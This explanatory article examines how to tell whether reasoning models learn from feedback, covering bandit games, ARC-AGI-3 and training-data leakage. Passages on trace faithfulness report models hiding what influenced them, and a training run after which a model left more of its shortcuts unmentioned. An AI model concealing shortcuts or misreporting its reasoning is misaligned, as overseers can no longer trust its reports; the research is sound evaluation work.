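# How to tell whether a reasoning model has learned from feedback in an interactive environment

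## What does it mean to learn a policy from feedback?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. Developers run such models as agents in interactive environments, such as games, simulated laboratories and code repositories, where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. A model that does well may have worked out the environment's rules from those results, or it may have seen the rules in training or found a working approach by chance. The difference matters when the model moves to an environment with new rules, because only the ability to work out rules is likely to carry over.

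The terms for telling these cases apart come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. A very small game is enough to introduce them.

### A game with five buttons

A player faces five buttons, coloured blue, green, red, yellow and purple. Each press gives one point or nothing. One button gives a point 60% of the time and the other four do so 40% of the time. The player has 100 presses and does not know which button is best. Pressing blue reveals nothing about whether green would have given a point, so the player has to use some presses on buttons that may well be bad. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used this game to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

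The player is the *agent*, and the system behind the buttons is the *environment*. Each press is an *action*. The environment responds with *feedback*, which can be an *observation* (something the agent sees, such as a new screen), a *reward* (a number that scores the action), or both. The buttons return only a reward. One run of 100 presses is an *episode*, and the recorded sequence of presses and payouts is its *trajectory*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has seen so far. "Press at random" is a policy. So is "press each button once, then always press the one with the best average", which is called Greedy. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as only such a rule, a function from the history so far to a probability for each next action.

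Random pressing earns 44 points on average, since one press in five lands on the good button (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44). Pressing the good button every time earns 60. Most of the results below fall in the narrow range between these two scores.

Each payout is weak evidence. Suppose an agent knows how often the good button and the others pay, but not which button is the good one. Blue starts with a 20% chance of being the good one. If the first press of blue pays, that chance rises to about 27%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 14%. An agent that presses only blue needs four more payouts than blanks before blue is more likely than not to be the good button. Feedback "supports" an action when it raises the probability that the action is the better one.

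### Learning in context and learning in the weights

A language model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to turn an input text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. Reinforcement learning in its usual form adjusts these weights after a batch of trajectories so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. The change would remain even if someone then deleted the trajectories.

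A model can also learn while its weights stay fixed. In the button experiment, the software around the model (its *harness*) sends it a new text before every press. The text describes the room and lists the past choices and their rewards. After two presses, for example, the list might show that blue gave a reward of 1 and green gave 0. Each press adds a line to the list. The weights perform the same computation as before, but on a different input, so the model can produce different probabilities.

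Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write this as

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, C_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights, *q* for the task description and *C*ₜ for the record of past trajectories and rewards available at episode *t*. Only *C*ₜ changes, and the policy changes with it. One could object that the policy never changed at all, because the full rule from histories to actions was there from the start. That is a matter of bookkeeping. On either description, what the model does at press 80 can depend on what happened at presses 1 to 79. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use the term in-context improvement for performance that rises as the record of the task grows.

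*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had models play 20 text games, five or ten times each, with hidden and often counterintuitive rules (in one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not). With the full history of earlier episodes in its prompt, Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points of normalised score between its first episodes and its last. When the harness deleted the history after each episode, it gained 0.3. Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 points with the history and lost 5.1 without it. Whatever the models learned from one episode to the next, they evidently learned through the history. The comparison doesn't show which part of the history mattered, because it contains the model's own actions as well as the feedback on them.

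*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning in context with learning in the weights on one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model worked through 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The paper scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

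| How the model could learn | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 28.8% |
| Weight updates only (the algorithm GRPO) | 37.0% |
| Record of past attempts only | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The models differed in behaviour as well as score. The model that could consult a record almost stopped looking up documentation for the apps, presumably because the record already contained the answers, while the model with updated weights looked things up almost as often as before. The record also had a drawback, because on the database tasks the model using it increasingly submitted its answer without running a single query to check it.

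Evaluations of reasoning models mostly leave the weights alone, so "learning" from here on means learning in context.

### Three routes to a good score

Suppose a model collects 56 points in one game of 100 presses. There are three ways it could have got there.

The model may have used *prior knowledge*, meaning what it learned in training. Suppose the designer always made green the good button and posted transcripts of the game online. A model trained on those transcripts could press green from the first move without using the payouts at all. It could average 60 points, which no learner can match, because a learner has to use some presses to find the good button.

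Prior knowledge can also have a delayed effect, which looks much more like learning. A model may need a few observations to recognise a game it has met before, after which its score jumps. Moeini and colleagues describe this as one hypothesis about early in-context systems, which did well only on tasks close to their training tasks. Under this hypothesis, the network identified the most similar training task and acted as if it were playing that one. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) warns more generally that people can mistake improvement due to priors for learning.

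The model may also have been lucky. A player that picks a button at the start and keeps pressing it will have the good one in one game out of five, and will average 60 points in those games. Even a player that keeps pressing a bad button gets 50 points or more in about 3% of games. Exhaustive search also relies on luck, but with more attempts. Random pressing averages 44 points, but someone who plays twenty random games and reports only the best will report a score of about 53.

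The remaining route is *adaptation*, a change in behaviour that the feedback causes and that improves performance. An adapting player spreads its early presses over all five buttons, then favours those that earn more points while still checking the others for a while. Its score rises from 44 points per hundred presses towards 60. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran a standard algorithm of this kind, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the average of any button it has rarely pressed. Over 1,000 games, its median was about 51 points. So a player that learned from the feedback will usually score lower than the one that remembered, and often lower than one that got lucky.

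### The causal definition

A score cannot distinguish these routes, so the definition depends on how feedback affects the model's actions. A model has learned from feedback if different feedback would have changed its actions in the direction that the new feedback supports.

A closely related idea appears in work on agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would behave the same way in a pipe too wide for it to block. In the paper's main example, a mouse on ice can go to a square on its left or right. It reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese is instead on the left with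 probability 0.9, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will choose left. The definition allows an agent to learn about the change by any means, including being told. Learning from feedback is narrower, because the agent must learn about the change from what the environment returns.

The definition can be tested on the buttons with two versions of a record. In the original, blue has given a reward eight times out of ten and green twice out of ten. The copy swaps the two buttons' rewards and keeps everything else the same. The test is to show the model each version and compare the probabilities of its next press. An adapting model is more likely to press blue on the original and green on the copy. The model that learned in training to press green does so on both, and the player that settled on a button at the start keeps pressing that button.

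The clause about direction is necessary. Abel and colleagues give the name plasticity to the influence of past observations on an agent's actions, and they build their measure of it on a quantity called directed information. Over a whole episode of *n* actions, with *O* for observations and *A* for actions, this is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the observations so far improve a prediction of the next action based on the earlier actions alone. The sum is zero for the player that never leaves its button. A perverse player leaves a button whenever it gets a reward and stays whenever it doesn't. Its actions depend entirely on feedback, so its sum is well above zero, but it averages about 43 points, slightly worse than random pressing.

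Another difficulty, which matters more in practice, is that a system can respond correctly to its present situation using rules it already has, without learning any. A thermostat reacts correctly to every change in temperature. But if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, which is why Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent on its own. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. A language model with fixed weights can count as an agent, but only through its growing record. To distinguish learning the rules from applying existing ones, a comparison in an environment with a changing state has to hold the current screen fixed and vary the results of earlier actions.

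A high score can mislead. In experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, GPT-4 played ten games of 100 presses with the plainest prompt and scored a median of about 53 points, a little above UCB. But in five of those games it never pressed the good button in the last fifty presses. It tended to commit to one button early, and in some games that happened to be the right one. Ten games are too few to read much into the medians, and the researchers note that total reward at this scale does not distinguish methods that work from methods that fail.

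Greedy has the opposite problem. It meets the causal definition of learning from feedback, because its choices depend on the payouts, but it often learns badly. If the good button fails on its first press and any other button pays, the good button's average stays at zero and Greedy never presses it again. This happens in about 35% of games. Other runs of bad luck can also make Greedy abandon the good button, and in 48% of 1,000 simulated games, it never pressed that button in the second half.

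The definition also covers an awkward case, a model that recognises a familiar game from its first few observations, since different observations would have led it to recognise a different game. The feedback caused the change, but it supplied only enough information to choose among games the model could already play. With five buttons, the model only has to learn which of five possibilities is true, so recognising and learning are the same. Distinguishing them requires an environment whose rules the model has not met.

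### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known attempt to build such environments is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the Foundation's in-house studio made them. Twenty-five are public demonstrations. The Foundation holds back the other 110, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition.

At each turn the agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of such grids when something moves, and then takes one action. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the interface has seven numbered actions and a reset, and each game offers only some of them. One action selects a cell by its coordinates, one is an undo, and the others are key presses whose effects differ from game to game.

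The standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but does not explain the rules or what counts as winning. The designers kept numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They allowed only what they call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, basic geometry and simple physics. They also tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them finished every level without having seen it before.

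The vocabulary of the button game also applies here, but the buttons return a reward after every press, whereas almost all the feedback here is observation. The agent sees whether the screen changes, and occasionally a level ends. The the causal definition still applies. If a key that used to push a block right started pushing it left, an agent that learns from feedback would notice within a few presses and plan its route accordingly.

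Each game consists of a series of levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced. A program that keeps trying can win some early levels by luck. In one game, random play wins the first level with a probability of exactly 1 in 355. For later levels, the designers required that a million random steps produce no win. Even so, the two top entries in a 2025 preview contest relied largely on search. One trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and the other built a map of the screens it had seen. Both explored as widely as they could so that they might hit a winning combination. Programs like these use feedback to avoid dead ends and wasted moves, but they have no account of the rules to take into the next level. They therefore need many actions to make progress, and the benchmark's score depends on how many actions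 an agent needs compared with a person.

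## What can a reasoning trace show, and what can it not?

Evaluators can often read a model's *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before each action. In the five-button game, the model might write "Green has paid most often so far, so I will keep pressing green" before press 41, and then press green. If green is the good button, an evaluator might conclude, almost entirely from the trace, that the model learned this from the payouts and pressed green for that reason.

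The conclusion can be wrong in three ways. The model may have learned about green in training, and written a sentence about payouts because such sentences usually come before such choices. It may have worked out the right rule from the payouts but chosen in some other way, such as by repeating the button that appears most often in its record. Or the rule may be wrong and the press may succeed anyway. For example, a model that uses the mistaken rule that green pays after every second blank will press green often and do well.

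### When the rule is right and the action ignores it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how often a correct calculation leads to the matching action. They had Gemma2 27B, an open-weight Google model, play a version of the button game in which each press returns a number instead of a point or a blank. They prompted the model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute each button's UCB value from the record, and act on the results. The UCB value is the button's average plus the bonus for rarely pressed buttons. It is infinite for an untried button, so the algorithm tries that button first.

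The researchers ran 64 games of 50 presses and scored both the reasoning and the action at every step. They recomputed the true UCB values from the record and counted the trace as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button. They did not require the numbers to match, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. They called an action optimal if the model pressed the button with the highest UCB value, and greedy if it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried while an untried one had a higher value.

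The trace was correct in 87% of steps. Where it was correct, the model took the optimal action 21% of the time and the greedy one 58% of the time. (The paper is not quite consistent: its introduction gives 64% for the greedy share, and an appendix gives 89% for correct traces.)

In a sample trace from the paper, the model has pressed blue four times, green seven times, and no other button. It correctly writes that the other buttons have infinite UCB values. A line later, it names green as the button with the highest value and presses it. Someone checking only whether the model knew the algorithm would miss this contradiction, which is noticeable when reading line by line.

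Because the prompt supplied the algorithm, a correct trace here shows that the model could carry out a known procedure, not that it had learned anything from the payouts. Gemma2 is also small and old by current standards. The model failed mostly because it didn't explore. When the harness made it try every button once at the start, Gemma2 27B came close to UCB's results.

Larger models still show a difference between what they write and what they do. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools a task required, and separately let them attempt the task with tools available. On 398 tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5.5 correctly answered that none were needed in 68% of cases but refrained from using any in only 33%. For GPT-5 the figures were 94% and 59%. A model's stated judgement can also be worse than its behaviour. GPT-4.1 correctly answered that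 no tools were needed in 27% of cases but refrained from using any in 52%.

A more direct test than these comparisons is to change the trace and see whether the action changes to match. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid. At every step the harness showed it the whole map and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves. The model had nothing to learn from feedback, so the experiment concerns only the link between reasoning and action.

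The researchers first looked for the point where the model settles on a move. They cut each trace at up to 80 places, added text that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. Across 1,276 decisions, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace, with a median of around 500 words or word fragments remaining.

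The next experiment, however, suggests that the text of a trace does influence the model's move. Okcu and colleagues paired the map from one decision with the opening of a trace from another decision that had ended in a different move. They made 396 such pairs and cut the borrowed trace at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. In its forced answers, the model gave the borrowed trace's move an average probability between 0.60 and 0.67, compared with between 0.13 and 0.17 for the move it had originally made on that map.

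The researchers added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to it in every case where the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the answer in only 9.6% of cases. So the text does influence the action, but a model can act on its own text without being influenced much by the reasons in it. The added sentence offered no argument beyond "looking at the grid again", and the model usually followed it.

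The quantity in the paper's title compares actions with beliefs inside the model. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate a belief *q* about the current state (the agent's position, the key and the door). They also fitted a value *g* to each state from the moves the model tended to choose. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the agent makes move *a* in state *s*, the belief-action gap is

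$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[g(T(s,a))]$$

This is the value lost by making move *a* instead of the best move under that belief. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss fell from 0.467 when the model answered immediately to 0.268 when it reasoned first. The probes located the agent less accurately after the reasoning than before it, so a more accurate representation of the map does not explain the improvement. The size of the effect is uncertain because, on states not used in the fitting, the fitted values predicted only 45% of the moves the model made after reasoning.

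In the same study, the model tried to walk into a wall three times. When the researchers asked it separately about each case, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. A model can therefore answer correctly about the environment and still act as if the answer were different. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and a separate question may bring out information that the model did not use when it chose.

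In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a similar gap in games where the model does have something to learn. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on a poker variant, a hidden-identity word game and repeated two-player games. In the repeated games, both players choose A or B each round. The prompt gives the payoffs and the history, but not the opponent's fixed probability of choosing each action. Sobotka et al. estimated the model's belief about those probabilities both with a probe and by asking the model, then worked out the best action under each belief.

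Acting on the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. However, the probe may have done part of the learning itself, because the researchers had trained it to predict the opponent's true strategy, and a similar predictor that read the history directly did almost as well. The beliefs the models stated when asked do not have this problem, and they also showed that the models had a usable estimate of the opponent and did not make full use of it.

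Part of the cause was a bias towards the letter A. When A was the better action, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, they gave it a much lower probability. The models produced no traces for these choices because the prompt allowed only a single-letter answer. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely closed when there were two actions but reopened when there were three.

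### Winning with the wrong theory

The later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game build on the earlier ones, so a model with a wrong theory of the game can win one level and fail the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from these two models, which stronger ones have since replaced. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18% on games that the public cannot see.

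The reviewers downloaded the logs of every run by the two models on the public games and wrote out a correct strategy for each game. They then had coding agents (Codex and Claude Code) compare the models' reasoning with that strategy step by step and identify where the reasoning went wrong. The analysis also included further passes to find patterns across games and across the two models, and a person checked the findings. The reviewers describe three kinds of failure but do not report how often each occurred, except to call the first the most common.

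In the most common kind of failure, a model correctly noticed what an action did but never worked out what it was for. In the game cd82, the goal was to recreate a target picture by turning a container the right way and dipping it. Opus knew by step 4 that one key rotated the container and saw at step 6 that another poured or dipped paint, but it did not combine the two. In cn04, it found by step 23 that it should rotate a shape and then place it, but it then tried to make whole shapes overlap. By step 60, it was mistaking a row of cells for a progress bar.

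The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, naming Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout, Pong and several others in their traces. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout and used actions to test rules that ls20 did not have. This is the clearest case of a trace revealing prior knowledge, because the model names the other game. A trace would not reveal prior knowledge this way if the knowledge happened to fit the game, or if the model used it without naming its source.

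The remaining failure was winning a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus won the first level in 37 actions. Its trace shows that it wrongly thought a click teleported the character it was controlling, but the first level could be won by clicking anyway. The second level required the real rules, which involve matching shapes and pushing. Opus changed its theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game. Anyone who saw only the first level would have thought the run was a quick, clean success.

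Opus did not always keep to a correct theory. In ar25, it recognised by step 4 that movements were mirrored, and it won the first level. At step 227 it discovered the second level's new element, a mirror axis it could move. It then turned to invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip, and scored 0.15%.

ARC Prize concludes that the two models failed in different ways. Opus settled quickly on a theory and acted on it, often wrongly. GPT-5.5 produced more theories, including correct ones, but did not commit to them. In ar25 it named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it correctly described two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but did not use this to make a plan.

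The comparison is flawed because the models' traces came from different set-ups. GPT-5.5 did not return its traces in the standard tests, so ARC Prize used runs in a separate "analysis mode", which prompts the model for more explicit descriptions of how it interprets the game and what it will try next. GPT-5.5's official score does not come from those runs. Asking for interpretations may well produce more of them, so some of the apparent difference between the models could be due to the set-ups.

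### Does the trace report what influenced the answer?

The ARC Prize reviewers had to assume that the theory in a trace was the one behind the model's moves. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. They usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint.

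*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this line of work, which began when Turpin and colleagues showed that hints could sway models that never mentioned them. Later tests gave mixed results. One found reasoning models substantially more faithful than models that do not reason at length, but it used only one kind of hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention what had influenced them, and as few as 25% of traces were faithful for some kinds of hint.

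*Lie to Me* also compared the reasoning of open-weight reasoning models with the answers that a user would see. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, which builds on this result, words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Keyword search is a crude measure, since a model can mention a hint without saying that it relied on it. Even so, an evaluator with only the final explanation, or a summary of the reasoning, is likely to miss influences that appear in the full trace.

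In an interactive environment the influence of interest is the record of feedback. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a definition that carries over. Let *P* be the prompt, *C* the trace and *A* the answer. The trace is complete if, for someone who already has the trace, the prompt gives almost no further help in predicting the answer:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

In the button game, *P* contains the record of presses and payouts, and *A* is the next press. An evaluator can hold the trace fixed, swap the payouts of blue and green in the record, and see whether the next press changes. If it does, something in the record affected the press without going through the trace. But a trace can be complete even if the model chose green directly from the record and only then wrote a sentence naming green. The definition therefore also requires the trace to be necessary, meaning that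 the model needs it to get from the prompt to the answer.

Training can make traces less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

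Models can also work things out without writing them down. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. So if a trace never mentions the payouts, an evaluator cannot conclude that the model ignored them.

### Predictions written before the action

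Traces are still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Traces are similarly useful for evaluating learning. Opus and GPT-5.5 both scored close to zero, and evaluators could not tell why from the scores. From the traces, they could find the step at which a run went wrong and get ideas for what to test next. For instance, if a model mentions Breakout in its trace, an evaluator can redraw the game so that it no longer resembles Breakout and see whether the model plays better.

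A model's reports can also help predict its mistakes. Okcu and colleagues tried to predict whether a model whose leading move was good would switch to a worse one within the next three sentences. A predictor that used only the model's shifting preferences scored 0.273 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.066. Adding the model's answers to questions about the map raised the score modestly, to 0.334.

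A reasoning trace is most useful as evidence when it contains a prediction. If a model predicts whether an action will earn a reward, the result tests that prediction, however convincing the trace sounds. An explanation written after the reward is weaker evidence, because the model can explain the reward under almost any theory.

Suppose a model has pressed buttons 40 times in the button game and knows that one button gives a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The table shows an example record and the conclusions that an ideal learner, one that makes the best possible use of the feedback, would draw from it.

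| Button | Payouts / presses | Chance of being the good button | Chance that the next press pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 3 / 8 | 11% | 42% |
| Green | 6 / 10 | 55% | 51% |
| Red | 2 / 7 | 7% | 41% |
| Yellow | 4 / 9 | 16% | 43% |
| Purple | 2 / 6 | 11% | 42% |

The harness now prompts the model to name the best button, predict how often that button will pay, and state which button it will press next. Suppose the model names green, predicts that it will pay 60% of the time, and says it will press green next. The record does favour green, but the model is overconfident, since the record supports only a 55% chance that green is the good button.

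Before continuing, the evaluator fixes a criterion, such as at least 11 payouts in the next 20 presses of green. Green will meet it about 76% of the time if it is the good button and about 13% of the time if it is a bad one. Thirteen payouts would raise the chance that green is the good button from 55% to 93%, while eight would lower it to 19%. One such test can easily mislead, so the evaluator has to repeat it over many games with a different good button in each.

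If the model gives a probability before every press, the evaluator can score the forecasts as well. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a payout as 1 and a blank as 0. Lower scores are better. For the good button, a forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average. A forecast of 50%, which claims no knowledge, scores 0.25, and a forecast of 90% scores 0.33. This test is slow in the button game, because it takes nearly 400 presses to tell 0.24 from 0.25 with reasonable confidence. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation usually has the same effect, so a wrong prediction can fail at once. In ka59, Opus could have written down where its character would appear after a click, and then clicked somewhere away from the targets. That single action might have shown that its theory was wrong.

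A model can predict payouts accurately without having learned them from feedback. If it learned in training that green is always the good button, for example, it will predict green's payouts very well. Experimenters can check for this by also asking for predictions before the first press. A model with no prior knowledge of the answer should then give every button the same 44% chance of paying, the rate for random pressing. If a model gives green 60% before any press, that figure did not come from feedback.

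Accurate predictions also don't show that the model acts on them. To test that, the evaluator checks whether the next press follows the rule in the trace, using a record on which different rules lead to different buttons. The record in the table is a poor choice because green has both the highest average and the most presses, so a model that merely repeats its most frequent action would also press green. In one test by Schmied and colleagues, Gemma2 2B, a smaller relative of the model they gave the UCB instructions, chose the most frequent button in its record 96% of the time, even though another button had given better rewards. If yellow had given a reward on 6 of 15 presses instead of 4 of 9, a model that follows the averages would still press green, while one that repeats its most frequent action would press yellow.

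Asking a model for predictions may change how it plays. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote a model's decoded belief into its prompt, its choices shifted considerably, although its payoffs did not reliably improve. A written prediction enters the model's context in much the same way. Evaluators can check for an effect by running some games without asking for predictions and comparing the presses.

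## How can memorised knowledge pass for learning?

The button game has only one fact to discover, so a model that memorised it in training will reveal this by naming green before the first press. Larger environments have many more facts that a model could already know, and some of that knowledge produces behaviour that looks like learning from start to finish.

### What can leak from training

Memorised knowledge can pass for learning most directly when the exact task is in the model's training data. Walkthroughs of the classic text adventure *Zork* have been online for decades. Cui, Yuan and colleagues have extended their 2025 benchmark, *TALES*, to newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, which they ran on the first *Zork* and 53 other text games written by people. On the first step of *Zork*, a summary of Astra's reasoning included the words "I know the classic walkthrough".

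Astra earned 24.9% of the available points across these games in 100 steps and 66.9% in 500. Earlier models also started on a remembered sequence, but they tended to fall into loops after a death or an unexpected event. Astra recovered and carried on, and Cui and colleagues think this explains its lead better than any extra knowledge of the games. Feedback therefore changed Astra's actions and improved its score. But Astra seems to have used that feedback partly to keep track of where it was in a plan it already had, so its score is weak evidence that it could work out a game nobody had written about.

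A program can replay an exact solution without using a model. The ARC Prize Foundation has released one that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by repeating recorded human moves.

Knowledge can also leak into a test when a model already knows a game's rules and good strategies, even if the particular position is new. *KORGym* (2025) is a collection of over fifty games intended to test reasoning independently of pretraining knowledge. It generates fresh boards from random seeds, so a model can't rely on memorised answers. But the games include Sudoku, Minesweeper, 2048, Tetris and the Tower of Hanoi, and a model has almost certainly read how to play them.

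A model can bring memorised knowledge to a new game if its training data covered similar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model cannot have read a guide to that game in training, but it could have read a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*, and much of that presumably carries over.

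The least obvious leak happens when a model trains on large numbers of synthetic tasks from the same family as the test tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple process that can produce millions of them. A developer asks a model to invent more tasks of the same kind and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains on the reasoning that worked, and repeats.

Memorised knowledge can pass for learning even when the test items are new. Suppose a benchmark consists of grid games with six keys. Each key has one of 20 effects, and each game has one of 50 ways to win, which makes 3.2 billion possible games. A developer who trains a model on a million of them, picked at random, covers about 0.03%, so nearly every test game will be new to the model. But the training games will include each way of winning about 20,000 times, and each effect on each key about 50,000 times. In a new game,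 the model can press each key once to see which of the 20 familiar effects it has, then look for one of 50 familiar goals, without having to work out a rule that wasn't in its training.

The model may not even need those presses. If games with striped blocks in the training set usually have the same rules, the model can guess the rules from the first screen. Its score then reflects learning that happened almost entirely in training.

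### Gemini 3 and the colour code

The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has already happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the two benchmarks before ARC-AGI-3. Their tasks are not interactive. Each shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. Each cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours and models receive as digits.

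The main published evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or any colours. The benchmark uses 3 for green and 6 for magenta. A model that knew the ten colours but guessed which digit went with which would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

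This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had met ARC material in training and could recognise it from the format of the digits alone. It is much weaker evidence that this exposure raised its scores. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or how much it helps. The public tasks and discussions of them have been online since 2019, so a model could have picked up the colour code without training on synthetic lookalikes. A model that knows 3 means green also still has to solve the puzzle.

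A more informative test would shuffle the digits differently for each task and compare the scores with those on the originals. Shuffling leaves the logic of each puzzle unchanged, so a lower score would suggest that familiarity with the usual digit code had been helping the model. If the score did not drop, the model might still have trained on similar puzzles, because a developer can shuffle the digits in those too.

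### Keeping the test away from the training data

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 kept their official test tasks private, which stopped models from memorising them. But the private tasks resembled the public ones, so a model could still prepare for them by practising on lookalikes of the public tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation gave the private games a wider range of mechanics, with limited overlap with the public set, so practising variations on the public games is no longer enough to prepare a model well.

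A model can still prepare on games that a developer invents more freely. There is also a small risk that the private games will leak when the Foundation tests commercial models, since it has to send the games to the companies' servers.

Comparing a model's public and private scores does not show how much it has memorised. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones in the official set-up. Familiarity with the public games might explain some of that gap, but the Foundation also made the private games harder for both people and models. The Foundation would need two sets that people find equally hard, with only one of them published, to isolate the effect of familiarity.

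The same uncertainty applies to the best results so far. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. With the second, it also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Astra was clearly not replaying public solutions, and its notes recorded rules, coordinates and plans specific to each game. But a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would also write such notes and need few actions, and the post gives no information on whether OpenAI used similar games in training. ARC Prize calls this kind of preparation "domain-specific overfitting", a term that also covers harnesses built for the benchmark. It tries to discount such preparation on its official leaderboard, but can do so only when it knows the preparation took place.

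The restriction to core knowledge prevents a model from using what it knows about words, symbols or conventions. The Foundation keeps the games' names private and identifies each game by a four-character code, because a name could hint at the goal. However, many existing puzzle games involve pushing, rotating and matching things, and ARC Prize found that models mistake the new games for old ones. It may also be easier to cover a small set of basic notions with lookalike games than to cover the whole of human culture.

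The designers also used program length to test whether two games were different enough. Suppose that programs of length *L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>B</sub> solve games A and B, and a single program of length *L*<sub>AB</sub> solves both. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats the games as probably too similar if the single program is at least 50% shorter than the other two put together:

$$L_{AB} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(L_A + L_B)$$

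This test detects a game that is just another game in new colours, because the same program would solve both. But the threshold is lenient. If each game needs a 100-line program and the two programs share 90 lines, a combined program needs about 110 lines, so the pair passes.

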